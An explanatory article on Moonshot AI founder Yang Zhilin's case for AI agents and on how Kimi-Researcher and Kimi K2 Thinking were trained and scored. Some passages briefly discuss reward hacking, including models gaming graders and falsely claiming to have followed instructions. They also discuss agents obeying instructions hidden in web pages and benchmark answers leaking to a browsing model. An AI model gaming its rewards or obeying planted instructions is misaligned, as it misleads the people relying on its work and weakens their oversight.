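# Yang Zhilin on AI agents: Kimi-Researcher, Kimi K2 Thinking and OK Computer

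## Who Yang Zhilin is and why he expects agents to come next

Yang Zhilin is the founder and chief executive of Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi AI models. Born in Shantou in 1992, he entered Tsinghua University to study thermodynamics, switched to computer science and graduated first in his class, then completed a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in four years, according to Caixin Global (2026). His best-known papers date from 2019. One of them introduced Transformer-XL, a language model that could draw on longer stretches of text, and handling long text later became Moonshot's first big theme. He started the company in early 2023 with his classmate Zhang Yutao, and its chatbot, Kimi Chat, came out that October. The K2 model followed in July 2025 with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and K3 a year later with 2.8 trillion. Both have open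 weights, which anyone may download and run under a licence. The coding start-up Cursor used Kimi to help build its own coding agent, Composer 2, according to Fortune (2026). By September 2026 Moonshot was valued at $50 billion and preparing to list in Hong Kong, and Yang owned about 51.8% of its domestic entity.

Yang expects the next large gains in AI to come from agents, and he thinks developers should train the ability to act into the model instead of building it into the software around the model. A language model is a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a fragment of one). An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps, choosing an action, reading the result and choosing again. Most of its actions are tool calls, in which the model writes a request for something outside itself, such as a web search or a run of some code, and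 receives the result as text. The software that carries out these requests and supplies the model's instructions, limits and memory is called the harness. The model's context window, measured in tokens, limits how much it can take into account at once.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. The model tries a task and receives a score, and training then makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. Supervised fine-tuning instead gives the model examples to copy.

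Two tests come up constantly in claims about agents. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI published in 2025, measures expert knowledge and reasoning. It has 2,500 questions from specialists in more than a hundred subjects, each with an answer that a grader can check. Developers run it both with and without tools, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which. BrowseComp, which OpenAI published in April 2025, has 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find on the web but easy to confirm. The question writers started with an obscure fact and described it through clues too vague to search for directly, so the test mostly measures persistence and skill in searching. Neither test is much like a job, because each question has one right answer, nobody changes the request halfway through, and a wrong action does no damage.

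### From long context to agents

In early 2024 Yang's main idea was memory. "Every problem is essentially a long-context problem," he told the Chinese publication Overseas Unicorn that February, in an interview that ChinaTalk published in English as *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*. He described the history of language models as a series of increases in context length. Word2vec used about five words of context, recurrent networks about twenty, their successors the LSTMs several dozen, and transformers (the design behind today's models) several thousand. By the time of the interview the figure was in the hundreds of thousands. He said a context of a billion tokens would solve the problems of the day.

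He wanted the context to be "lossless" as well as long, so that a model could recover any detail from what it had read. One reason was that he saw large models as a new kind of computer, and computers have always needed more memory. The other was personalisation. If a user's whole history with the model fits into the context window, nobody has to retrain the model for that user, so Yang expected fine-tuning to die out.

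Agents were only a small part of this picture. Yang divided the technology into layers. The bottom layer was next-token prediction at ever larger scale, which every company shared. The next layer consisted of two unsolved problems: how to represent the whole world in a form a model can process, and how to get past the shortage of data by having AI improve itself. In the top layer, he listed "various agent functionalities" alongside long context, multi-step planning and a few other items.

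His remarks on the data shortage have held up better than the billion-token claim. He compared a model to a box with a power cable and a data cable, and said the next generation would have to work without the data cable. He predicted that by 2025 or 2026, most of a model's computation would go into data the model had generated itself. He was talking about synthetic data, but reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts also fits the description well, and his company turned to that next.

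Kimi became famous in China for its long context in early 2024, when it began to accept two million Chinese characters. In January 2025, the rival lab DeepSeek drew the world's attention with a cheap, strong reasoning model. Moonshot then cut its advertising, dropped its K1 model and put its resources into K2, according to Caixin Global. Yang also interviewed a senior recruit that January. In Liu (2026), a long report from inside the company, the recruit recalls that the first thing Yang said after the greetings was "Reinforcement learning is the future." The recruit admires Yang and was recalling the conversation more than a year later. But Moonshot published its own reasoning model, k1.5, within days of DeepSeek's, and it was also trained with reinforcement learning, so Yang probably believed this before DeepSeek's success forced Moonshot to change strategy.

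Yang first wanted long context so that a chatbot could remember its user, but by January 2026 he valued it for agents. At AGI-Next, a summit in Beijing, he argued that transformers barely beat LSTMs on short texts but do far better on long ones, and that agents need to handle long texts, according to the summary in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Every tool result enters an agent's context window and stays there unless something removes it. An agent that makes 300 tool calls and gets back 1,000 tokens each time has 300,000 tokens to keep track of, not counting its own thinking. If it loses a detail from step 12, it may repeat the search or contradict itself at step 200.

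### The brain in a tank

Yang made his fullest case for agents in a ninety-minute interview with the Chinese journalist Zhang Xiaojun in August 2025, a few weeks after K2's release. Many English readers first saw it in July 2026, when The AI Corner's newsletter *Yang Zhilin's Agent Playbook* presented the conversation as new. The newsletter quoted a rough machine translation, in which Anthropic's model Claude becomes "Cloud" and a scaling law becomes a "scaling load". The English quotations below come from that translation and are approximate.

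Yang compares a pure reasoning model to a brain in a fish tank: "It does not need to interact with the outside world." It may think for a very long time before it answers. An agent searches, runs code and uses the results to decide what to do next. Yang treats longer thought and more actions as two ways to spend more tokens before committing to a result, which is usually called test-time scaling.

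He then cites Claude as proof that a model can be better at one of the two abilities than the other. In the summer of 2025, he said that Claude's reasoning was not especially strong, but "its performance as an agent is very high". He thought Anthropic had deliberately bet on interaction over isolated thought.

Agents improved fastest at programming because code is easy to check. Tests either pass or fail, and reinforcement learning needs that kind of signal. Yang thinks it would be a mistake to stop at coding, which he compares to the "fingertips" of a hand. He wants the whole hand, a general agent that happens to be good at coding. He still gives code a special role because it is the common language for automating anything digital, and people in law and design already use coding tools for jobs far from programming.

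Laid out as premises, the case needs four things to be true:

- Spending more tokens on actions keeps improving results, as spending more on thought does.
- The outside world supplies something that thought alone cannot.
- A lab can train agent skill separately, without first having the best reasoner.
- Skill from tasks that are easy to check will carry over to tasks that are not.

The claim about the outside world is the safest, because a model can't learn by thinking alone what was on a web page this morning or whether a program crashes on a particular machine. This matters less for a mathematical problem, where the question already contains everything necessary. Developers can measure whether more actions keep helping, and Moonshot's later systems provide some measurements. The other two premises are much less certain, and Yang has doubts about carry-over.

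### Does agent skill separate from reasoning?

Claude is only suggestive evidence that agent skill is separate from reasoning. Yang was comparing finished products from different companies, which differ in size, training data and harness as well as in how much their makers cared about tool use. Claude was also a weak reasoner only compared with the very best models of mid-2025, and it reasoned well by any wider standard. The example therefore fits the claim that, among models that already reason well, agent skill depends heavily on something else. It doesn't support the stronger claim that a poor reasoner could make a good agent. The newsletter's advice to founders, to build for feedback loops even where raw reasoning lags, is closer to that stronger claim.

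The modest claim should hold because small differences in reliability compound over a long task. Suppose a task takes 300 steps, each step succeeds independently, and the model never repairs a mistake. A model that gets 99% of steps right finishes the task about 5% of the time, while one that gets 99.9% right finishes about 74% of the time. The two would score almost the same on an exam made of single questions. Real agents can notice an error and go back, so their errors compound less, but exams barely test those skills. Two models with the same exam score can therefore perform very differently on a long task.

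Tang Jie, who taught Yang at Tsinghua and later co-founded the rival company Zhipu, described a relevant case at AGI-Next. In July 2025 Zhipu released GLM-4.5, a model that combined reasoning, coding and agent skills and scored well on tests of all three. But when users asked it to write a playable version of Plants vs. Zombies from a single prompt, the result was full of bugs. Zhipu then collected a large number of programming environments and ran reinforcement learning in them. Tang reported very good scores afterwards on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software.

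This partly supports Yang, since practice in a live environment apparently added something that good test scores had not captured. But GLM-4.5 had already had agent training, so the gap Tang found was between test tasks and real ones, not between reasoning and acting. Comparing Claude with its competitors cannot settle whether Yang's premise is right. Stronger evidence would come from training one copy of a base model to think longer and another to use tools, then running both on reasoning and agent tests with the same harness. Yang's premise would be well supported if tool training raised only the agent scores and training to think longer raised only the reasoning scores.

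Moonshot soon combined the two approaches in its next major release, Kimi K2 Thinking, which reasons between tool calls. This is consistent with the idea of two ways to scale, since a developer can use both at once, but it suggests that an agent still benefits from reasoning well.

### Poor generalisation and the five levels

In the August 2025 interview, Yang worried that the skills an agent learns with one set of tools and tasks carry over poorly to others. That would undermine the hope that training on particular tasks will lead to general ability. A model may do very well on the tasks its developers prepared but do badly when a customer connects an unfamiliar database.

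He discussed the problem using a scale that OpenAI devised in 2024, which has five levels: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators (systems that help to invent things) and organisations (systems that do the work of a whole organisation). Yang does not think the levels have to be reached in order. In his view, Claude had reached a high standard as an agent without perfecting the reasoner level, and fixing agents' poor generalisation might require work at the innovator level, in the form of AI that helps to train AI.

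A human team can build only so many practice environments and ways to score the results. If models could write the tasks, simulate the tools and judge the outcomes, training could cover far more of the situations agents face in use. This extends the 2024 idea of unplugging the data cable, with whole practice environments in place of synthetic text.

The difficulty is judging the agent's work. Code was the easy case because a test suite can check it. A legal memorandum has no test suite, and if a model grades it, the model in training can learn to get high grades without writing a good memorandum. Producing many more environments doesn't solve this, and may make it worse if nobody has time to inspect them. So the proposal seems plausible for widening the range of tools an agent can handle, but much less certain for work whose quality is a matter of judgement. It also makes the forecast somewhat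 circular, because agents are supposed to come next, but making them general may require a technology from the level above them.

In the same interview, Yang said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "may be a direction" rather than a definite point reached overnight. He pointed out that models already beat nearly all people at mathematics and programming contests, and compared AI's economic effects to those of the steam engine, which took a century to reorganise production after the mechanical breakthrough.

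### The talks of 2026

In his public talks in 2026, Yang turned from why agents matter to what makes them stronger. At AGI-Next in January he named two ways to improve them, token efficiency and long context. Token efficiency is how much a model learns from each token of training data. It matters because the supply of high-quality data has reached a limit, as Yang had conceded in the 2025 interview. Moonshot responded by changing the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. Nearly everyone had used an optimiser called Adam for a decade, but Moonshot switched to a newer one called Muon. Yang said this doubled token efficiency, so that training on 30 trillion tokens is as effective as training on 60 trillion was before.

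Yang presented Kimi Linear, a design for future models that is meant to handle long contexts. A standard transformer uses full attention, in which each token attends to every earlier one. Computation therefore grows roughly with the square of the text's length, so ten times the text takes about a hundred times the computation. Linear attention instead carries forward a running summary of fixed size, so computation grows in proportion to length. According to ChinaTalk, Yang reported that Kimi Linear beat full attention on long tasks while running six to ten times faster. That would save a lot of computation at every step for an agent whose context holds hundreds of thousands of tokens.

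In March, at Nvidia's GTC conference, he added a third way to improve models, which is to have groups of agents share a task. Li (2026), in *月之暗面Kimi杨植麟 GTC 2026 演讲*, reported him as saying that if the gains from token efficiency, long context and agent groups could be multiplied together, models would show far more intelligence than they do now. Three doublings would give a factor of eight if they were independent, but these gains probably aren't. One reason to divide a task among agents is that each then has less to hold in its context window, so a group is partly a substitute for long context. Better token efficiency during training is more likely to be independent, because it improves the model whatever the task.

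A week later, at the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing, he put the same programme in more general terms: building large models is in essence turning more energy into intelligence, and the contest is over the efficiency of the conversion. Li (2026), in *2026中关村论坛|杨植麟*, also has him attacking the habit of treating decade-old components as fixed standards. (There is a mild tension with January, when he had said that intelligence is unlike electricity because tokens from different models are not interchangeable, and that future models would need more "taste".)

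Moonshot had a practical reason for this interest in efficiency. Yutong Zhang, the company's president, said earlier in the year that it "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute", at a time when American export controls kept the most advanced chips from Chinese developers. That is the company's explanation, not Yang's, but it fits his programme closely. The talks are only partly about agents, since a better optimiser and more efficient attention would also help a chatbot. Yang ties them to agents mainly because long tasks suffer most when either is lacking.

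Not everyone in China found Yang's vision persuasive. In an April 2026 column, *Kimi's problem is not with its competitors, but with its starting point*, Ermao contrasted Yang's stage talks about agents and AI-led research with a market that looks at products. Yang seldom answers such criticism in public. In September 2026 Caixin Global described him as a founder who rarely gives interviews and has no public social-media account, which is why a conversation from the summer of 2025 is still such an important source for his views.

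### What Yang says about risk

When Zhang Xiaojun asked whether AI might destroy civilisation, Yang said he did not think so. He added that "you can't say that there is no risk", but that people can do a great deal about it. He described AI as a magnifier of human civilisation. He expects it to take over most creative work in time, while leaving experience and love to people. He also expects the economic transition to take years and to require new ways for people to earn a share of the value.

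At AGI-Next he quoted an exchange with Kimi, his company's own model, about why to keep developing AGI. The reasons given were that abandoning it would mean giving up the upper bound of human civilisation, and that fear must not halt progress. This argument is thin because it covers only what would be lost by stopping for good, and not slower or more careful development, which is what most people who worry about AI propose.

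When Moonshot's founders took questions on Reddit in November 2025, one reply included a joke that the company might close its models if they became too dangerous. Nobody can recall open weights once people have downloaded them, so such a policy would need a test for danger before release, and there was none in the reply.

Yang's most technical remark is about managing people. He says that running a team by supervised fine-tuning means telling everyone exactly what to do, which stops the team from inventing. Running it by reinforcement learning means setting a reward and letting people find their own way, but he says the manager is then "easily hacked", because people chase the measure and forget the goal. Engineers call the same failure in a model reward hacking. Yang admits that he has not found the right balance between the two approaches.

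He has said much less about what reward hacking would mean in the agents he wants to build. When a chatbot games its reward, it produces a bad answer that a person then reads. An agent in the middle of a long task may have access to files, accounts and a web browser while nobody is watching, and it can delete the wrong thing or obey an instruction a stranger has hidden in a web page. Yang's remarks on risk cover civilisation, jobs and the case for continuing to develop AI, but he hardly discusses who should check an agent's work at step 150 or which actions should require permission.

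## Kimi-Researcher: an agent trained by reward for correct answers

Moonshot already had an agent of the kind Yang described in his August interview. On 20 June 2025 it began a limited test of Kimi-Researcher, which takes a question, searches the web and writes up what it finds. Moonshot trained a single model on whole attempts at a task, rewarding success and giving it no procedure to follow, a method the company called end-to-end agentic reinforcement learning. 李 (2025) relayed a description of it as a "zero-structure" agent in *Kimi首个Agent开启小范围灰度测试 性能超OpenAI、Gemini*. The technical account is Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi-Researcher* (2025), which presents the company's arguments, not Yang's own words.

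### One loop and three tools

The model has a search tool that can run several queries at once, a browser that returns web pages as text, and a tool for running code. At each step of a run, it reads the current state, which at the start holds its instructions, a description of the tools and the user's question. It then writes some reasoning and an action. If the action is a tool call, the harness carries it out, and a context manager builds the next state from the old state, the reasoning and the result. The run ends when the action is "finish". The model decides how many searches to make and when to stop reading and start calculating.

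An average task takes 23 reasoning steps. According to Moonshot AI's help page *Kimi Deep Research Overview*, a task also involves an average of 74 search keywords and 206 web addresses, and usually takes 10 to 25 minutes. The page also shows that the product has more structure than "zero-structure" suggests. The system first asks the user to clarify the question, then the model is free to decide how to research it, and the system finishes with a written report and a visual version of it.

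### The case against workflows and imitation

Moonshot contrasted this design with two older ways to build agents. In a workflow, developers give several models fixed roles, such as planner, searcher and writer, and coordinate them with prompts. Moonshot granted that this works, but objected that developers fit each workflow to one version of a model and must keep revising it by hand. In the other method, supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate demonstrations. Moonshot objected that good demonstrations are hard to produce for a task with dozens of steps on a changing web, and that they tie the model to the tools used in them.

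These arguments are mostly about maintenance and don't show that a trained agent gives better answers than a good workflow. Training also requires maintenance, since a new base model needs a new round of reinforcement learning. Kimi-Researcher learned with particular tools, including Moonshot's in-house search, so only a test with unfamiliar tools could show whether it adapts better than an agent trained by imitation.

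Whether a workflow beats a single agent seems to depend heavily on the task. *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026) compared the two on the same untrained model with the same computing budget. On 200 questions about long documents, the single agent got 48% right and the workflow got 40.5%. On a deliberately harder version of that test, the single agent got 12.3% and the workflow got 51.6%. The reversal is probably due partly to how the harder version was made, because the researchers were looking for tasks that a single agent could not already solve.

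Reinforcement learning is also hard on the open web. The same search can return different pages on different days, so an action that worked once may fail the next time. A long attempt earns one reward for dozens of decisions, so it is hard to tell the good decisions from the bad. The developer also needs many difficult questions with known answers. For *Kimi K2.5* (2026), in which several agents share a task, Moonshot gave up training everything together. It trained only the coordinating model and froze the sub-agents, partly because it was unclear which agent deserved the credit.

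### Training on questions with known answers

Moonshot built some tasks that a model can't solve, or can solve only very inefficiently, without particular tools, and others that demand heavy reasoning. An automatic pipeline generated questions, extracted a reliable answer for each, and removed the ambiguous, trivial and incorrect ones. The pipeline had a model try each question several times so that Moonshot could drop the easy ones.

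ASearcher, an open project from Tsinghua University and Ant Group, gives an example of such a pipeline. In *Beyond Ten Turns*, Gao, Fu and colleagues (2025) started with the question "When was Michael P. Hein born?" Their software replaced the name with facts about Hein, then made those facts vaguer. In the final version, the model has to find the birth date of a county executive in New York State who allowed "a historic mountain railway" to keep operating. The answer is the same date, so a grader can still check it, but the model must first work out who the person is.

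Moonshot trained the model mainly with REINFORCE, one of the oldest reinforcement learning algorithms. Each attempt produces a trajectory, which is a record of the model's thoughts, its actions and their results. The outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, so REINFORCE makes every action in a successful trajectory more likely, including wasted searches. Over many attempts, useful actions become more common because they appear more often in successful trajectories.

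According to *Complete Analysis of Moonshot AI Kimi-Researcher*, a blog post by the software vendor ThakiCloud, Moonshot trained the model only on trajectories from its current version and discarded some failures, since too much negative feedback can stop a model from trying new things. An independent study, *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025), found that a variant of REINFORCE learned more from each sample than GRPO, the more popular algorithm, and attributed the advantage to using only trajectories from the current model.

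### A smaller reward for slower success

Moonshot also wanted the model to be efficient. In a correct trajectory of T steps, step i earns

r × γ^(T − i)

where r is the outcome reward and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. The last step earns the full r, and each earlier step earns a little less than the one after it. Take r = 1 and, for illustration, γ = 0.95. The first action in a correct 10-step run earns 0.95^9, or about 0.63. In a correct 30-step run it earns 0.95^29, or about 0.23. Both runs found the answer, but training reinforces the opening of the short one almost three times as strongly, so the model learns to prefer openings that lead to an answer quickly.

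The formula applies only to correct trajectories, so it doesn't reward quick guesses that turn out wrong, but it does discourage checking. If the model has an answer that is 80% likely to be right and γ = 0.95, one more search is worth making only if it raises that chance above 84%. Ten more steps would have to raise a 50% chance to more than 83%. That may be sensible for trivia, but not for a medical question, where a mistake is far worse than a few more minutes of searching. The decay also weakens the training signal for early decisions in long investigations. In a correct 50-step run, the first action earns only 0.08, even if the whole result depended on it.

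*SAAS* (2026) similarly objects that penalising every search equally also suppresses searches the model needs. It instead penalises searching only when the question needs none, or when the model goes beyond the shortest successful run. By contrast, *Learning to Explore* (2026) reports that agents trained with a discount factor close to 1 took many more steps and gathered redundant material that interfered with their decisions. That discount applies to rewards for exploration, so we can infer little from its best value about Moonshot's, but some pressure towards brevity is probably useful. Kimi-Researcher evidently kept some habit of checking, because ThakiCloud describes it making extra searches to verify answers to apparently simple questions.

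### Making room for long runs

Moonshot says an agent that keeps every document it opens can overflow its context window within 10 iterations. Kimi-Researcher's context management lets the model keep important information and discard documents it doesn't need, which extended single runs to more than 50 iterations. In an early ablation, a model trained with context management used 30% more iterations than one trained without it and performed better, though Moonshot did not say how much better.

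The 30% increase looks small beside a jump from 10 iterations to 50. Context overflow at 10 iterations is probably a bad case, and most tasks don't need 50. The ablation also shows that Moonshot wasn't simply trying to shorten runs. The reward decay discourages steps that add nothing, while context management allows extra steps when they help.

ASearcher managed long runs with a much cruder rule. Its harness discards the model's full reasoning, keeps short summaries, and shows the model only the most recent 25,000 characters of history. Some training runs still exceeded 100 tool calls, so a model can work for a long time without learning what to discard, although ASearcher did learn to write better summaries of the pages it read.

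### The scores of June 2025

Kimi-Researcher scored 26.9% on Humanity's Last Exam with one attempt per question, up from 8.6% before training. It scored 40.17% when Moonshot counted a question as solved if any of four attempts was right. A user who doesn't know the answer can't pick the right attempt out of four, so 26.9% better reflects what a user can expect. On xbench-DeepSearch, a test of difficult web searches, Kimi-Researcher averaged 69% over four runs.

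OpenAI's o3-mini model judged all of Kimi-Researcher's answers, while Moonshot took its competitors' scores from papers and leaderboards. Kimi-Researcher's leads were too small to be reliable given that difference. Gao and colleagues list OpenAI's Deep Research at 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam and OpenAI's o3 at 66.7% on xbench-DeepSearch. The xbench test has fewer than 200 questions, so Kimi-Researcher's lead there is fewer than five questions. It was level with the best systems of June 2025, but its scores have since been surpassed. K2 Thinking reached 44.9% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools that November, according to *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques*.

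These tests also measure less than the product is meant to do. Its reports average more than 10,000 Chinese characters and cite about 26 sources, and a report can get every fact right and still argue badly. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company StepFun, makes a similar objection, stating that "search is not equivalent to research". StepFun trained its own agent partly by imitation and then by reinforcement learning with a checklist-based grader, and experts rated its reports above Kimi-Researcher's. The ranking deserves some suspicion because StepFun is a competitor and designed the test. But the objection is good, and it is close to Yang's own worry about whether skills carry over from training tasks.

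### Did the training cause the gain?

Moonshot called the rise from 8.6% to 26.9% "compelling evidence" for end-to-end reinforcement learning. Training very probably improved the model, but Moonshot took both measurements itself, on an undisclosed internal model. It explicitly excluded multi-agent workflows from its results and published no comparison with a workflow built on the same model. It's also unclear how well the starting model could use the tools, and tools alone can produce a large gain.

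ASearcher provides the missing comparison, but on a different model. Gao and colleagues gave QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, search and browsing tools and trained it with a reward only at the end of each attempt. Each attempt could last up to 128 turns, and training took about 16,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips. They also tested other agents based on QwQ-32B. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, averaged over four runs. GAIA tests general assistants, and Frames uses questions that require several documents.

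| Agent based on QwQ-32B | GAIA | xbench-DeepSearch | Frames |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No tools | 23.1 | 11.8 | 29.9 |
| Search-o1: hand-built search procedure, no training | 48.1 | 40.3 | 63.6 |
| SimpleDeepSearcher: imitation of recorded searches | 47.6 | 35.8 | 67.0 |
| ASearcher: end-to-end reinforcement learning | 58.7 | 51.1 | 74.5 |

Reinforcement learning beat both alternatives on all three tests, which is real support for Moonshot's position. But on xbench-DeepSearch, Search-o1 gained 28.5 points over the bare model without any training, and ASearcher's lead over Search-o1 was only 10.8. ASearcher's own before-and-after gain was 22.4 points, about twice that lead, because its untrained version was worse than Search-o1. Moonshot's 18.3-point gain is also a before-and-after figure, so it may overstate the advantage over a good workflow in the same way. (Search-o1 is a fairly simple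 procedure, and a more elaborate workflow might have done better still.)

*Reach or Solve?* (Liu and Qian, 2026) provides further evidence for reinforcement learning over imitation. In its experiments, one model began a simulated household task and another finished it from where the first stopped. The model trained with reinforcement learning got within two actions of success about six times as often as the one trained by imitation, and was also better at finishing from identical positions. The corresponding skills for Kimi-Researcher are finding the right material and drawing the right answer from it, which its overall score can't separate.

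With one run per question, ASearcher scored 51.1% on xbench-DeepSearch, well below Kimi-Researcher's 69%. It reached 75% only when a second model, DeepSeek-V3, summarised the web pages and combined the conclusions of 16 separate runs. *Unlocking Long-Horizon Agentic Search with Large-Scale End-to-End RL* (Gao, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the version published at the ICLR conference, describes this as outperforming Kimi-Researcher, but the comparison is between 16 runs with a helper model and Kimi-Researcher's single-run average. The more important result is that an outside group made the approach work on an open model.

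inclusionAI's *ASearcher* collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face contains the weights and the training data, so anyone can examine the result. Moonshot said in June 2025 that it planned to release Kimi-Researcher's base model and the trained version "in the following months". As of December 2026 it appears to have released neither under that name. The European Open Source AI Index links to weights for K2's base model, but Moonshot has not identified that model as Kimi-Researcher's starting point. Its *Kimi K2* launch post also directed users to Researcher as a separate product. Until Moonshot releases Kimi-Researcher's base model, outsiders can't test it in a good workflow to see how much of the 18.3 points remains.

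## Kimi K2 Thinking: reasoning across hundreds of tool calls

Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025. Like Kimi-Researcher, it reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and reasons again, but it is a general model rather than one built for a single job. It has open weights, so outsiders could test it. Moonshot made it by further training K2, its July 2025 model, and has explained K2's tool training in far more detail than K2 Thinking's.

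K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion for each token. Its layers contain 384 small networks called experts, and the model selects eight for each token, which reduces the computation needed for long outputs. Moonshot also gave K2 half as many attention heads (the parts that relate tokens to one another) as DeepSeek-V3. With 128,000 tokens of context, doubling the heads would have added 83% to the computation for a very small gain in quality, so using fewer heads is sensible for a model meant to run as an agent.

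### How K2 learned to use tools

Ordinary text contains few records of agents at work, so Moonshot AI generated its own. In its technical report on K2, the company describes collecting more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub and producing over 20,000 synthetic ones for fields such as financial trading and robot control. It then created thousands of agents, each with its own instructions and set of tools. Every task came with a rubric that defined success and the expected tool use.

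A language model then played the user, and a simulator stood in for the tools. The simulator kept track of earlier changes and sometimes returned errors or partial results. For example, an agent with calendar tools might have to move a meeting for a user who forgets to mention the time zone. Another model judged each trajectory against the rubric, and Moonshot kept only the successful ones. For programming tasks, where simulation would be a poor substitute, the agents ran real code against real tests.

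K2 learned from these trajectories by imitation, the method Moonshot had criticised a month earlier when it presented Kimi-Researcher. Generating the trajectories automatically across thousands of toolsets partly answers Moonshot's objections about scarce demonstrations and narrow tools. It is also an early version of what Yang proposed in August, which was to have AI build the practice environments. But K2 could only learn how the simulator behaved, and it was trained to copy any mistakes the judge missed.

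Reinforcement learning came next. For mathematics, logic and programming, Moonshot used rewards that software can check, such as whether a repaired program passes its tests. For each problem the model writes several answers, and training minimises the average of

[r − r̄ − τ × log(p_new / p_old)]²

Here r is an answer's reward, r̄ is the average reward for that problem, and p_new and p_old are the answer's probabilities under the updated and previous models. The constant τ (tau) limits how far the model moves. If one answer in four is right, r̄ is 0.25, so the right answer scores 0.75 above average and each wrong one 0.25 below. Training then makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every reward equals the average and the rewards don't favor any answer over another, so Moonshot selected problems of moderate difficulty.

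Creative writing and open-ended questions have no such check, so K2 compared pairs of its own answers against rubrics. Moonshot kept updating this internal critic on problems with checkable answers, hoping its judgement would improve elsewhere too. Moonshot also added a check for answers that falsely claim to have followed an instruction, a simple form of reward hacking. These precautions are reasonable, but they rely on improvements carrying over from checkable to uncheckable work, which Yang was unsure about.

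### Thinking between tool calls

K2 answered without extended reasoning. K2 Thinking has the same architecture and number of parameters, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2-Thinking* (2025), so its gains over K2 came from additional training. Its main new behaviour is interleaved thinking, or reasoning between tool calls. This lets it drop a plan once a search result rules it out, whereas a model that plans only at the start can keep following it.

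Moonshot didn't invent the practice of alternating thinking with tool calls. Interconnects' *5 Thoughts on Kimi K2 Thinking* notes that Claude was already known for it and that the Chinese model MiniMax M2 had shipped with it three days earlier. Kimi-Researcher also reasoned before each action. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi Founder's AMA Recap*, the team said in a Reddit question session that this alternation was one of the challenges in making Kimi K2 Thinking.

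Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* says the model can make up to 200 to 300 tool calls in sequence without human help. It describes this as test-time scaling of both thinking tokens and steps. On Humanity's Last Exam, the model was allowed up to 120 steps with 48,000 reasoning tokens each, and on search tasks up to 300 steps with 24,000 each. Those limits allow about 5.8 million and 7.2 million reasoning tokens per question, though typical runs must use far less. The 300-call figure matches the step limit on the search tests, so it may partly reflect where Moonshot stopped the runs. The announcement gives no success rate for runs that long.

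In Moonshot's best-known example, which is much shorter, the model solved a PhD-level mathematics problem in 23 rounds of reasoning and tool use. It looked up relevant literature, ran calculations and reached the correct answer, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records*. A search can supply a known result that the model doesn't recall, and code can do algebra or arithmetic more reliably than the model can in prose. Between tool calls, the model has to work out whether the result applies and what to calculate next. In another demonstration, the model was asked to identify a person from clues about a college degree, a career in American football and roles in films and television. It searched several sources and named the former player Jimmy Gary Jr.

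Both examples are successes that Moonshot chose to publish. They show how the model works, but not how often it works.

### Why 300 steps are hard

Without repair, a task of n independent steps, each with a success rate of p, succeeds with probability pⁿ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the longest task a model can complete with a chosen success rate s:

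H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Success over 30 steps | Success over 300 steps | Steps at even odds |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 99% | 74% | 5% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 86% | 22% | 138 |
| 99.77% | 93% | 50% | 301 |
| 99.9% | 97% | 74% | 693 |

A model with 99% accuracy per step looks dependable over 30 steps. To have an even chance of completing 300 steps without a mistake, it needs about 99.77% accuracy per step, which means making fewer than a quarter as many mistakes.

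An agent doesn't need to be nearly flawless if it can correct its own errors. If the model still errs on 1% of steps but catches and fixes 77% of those errors before they do harm, its harmful error rate falls to 0.23%, which gives it about a 50% chance of success over 300 steps. If it catches 90%, it succeeds about 74% of the time, even though it still makes an average of three mistakes per run.

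Checking every step with an extra call would turn 300 steps into 600. Checking also works only when errors are visible and reversible. A program crash is easy to notice, but a misread date may go unnoticed until the end, and checking can't undo a sent email. A useless web search usually wastes only time, which is probably a large part of why search agents can run for hundreds of calls.

The assumption of independent errors is also wrong, and long runs fail more often than it predicts. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named words one at a time and asked for a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but its chance of a mistake-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns.

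The researchers then edited the record of earlier turns to vary the number of wrong totals. K2 was nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but it got worse as they added errors. Models tend to continue patterns in their context, including patterns of mistakes. Larger models were no less prone to this. Qwen3 models that think before answering were unaffected, even when every previous answer was wrong.

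That is good evidence for reasoning at each step, and suggests the benefit goes beyond spending more computation. But the experiment did not include K2 Thinking, and adding numbers is far simpler than research. In the thinking runs, the models did not refer back to their earlier answers, which may be why the errors did no damage. A real agent often has to build on its earlier conclusions.

### Moonshot's scores

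K2 Thinking scored 44.9% on Humanity's Last Exam with search, browsing and code. Without tools, Artificial Analysis measured 22.3%, so tools account for roughly half the score. OpenAI's official score for GPT-5 with tools is 35.2%, but Moonshot AI noted that this covers the full exam, which includes questions with images, while K2 Thinking reads only text. On the text-only questions, Moonshot measured GPT-5 at 41.7%, which cuts K2 Thinking's lead from almost ten points to about three. Moonshot took other comparison scores from rivals' announcements and public leaderboards, and ran its own tests where it found none.

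The exam's answers also appear to have leaked. When the model could visit Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, its score rose to 51.3%. Moonshot attributed the rise to possible data leakage, blocked the site and reported the lower score of 44.9%. It deserves credit for disclosing this. But copies of the questions elsewhere on the web would still be accessible, so the model may have looked up some answers even with Hugging Face blocked. The same could be true of any rival tested with a browser.

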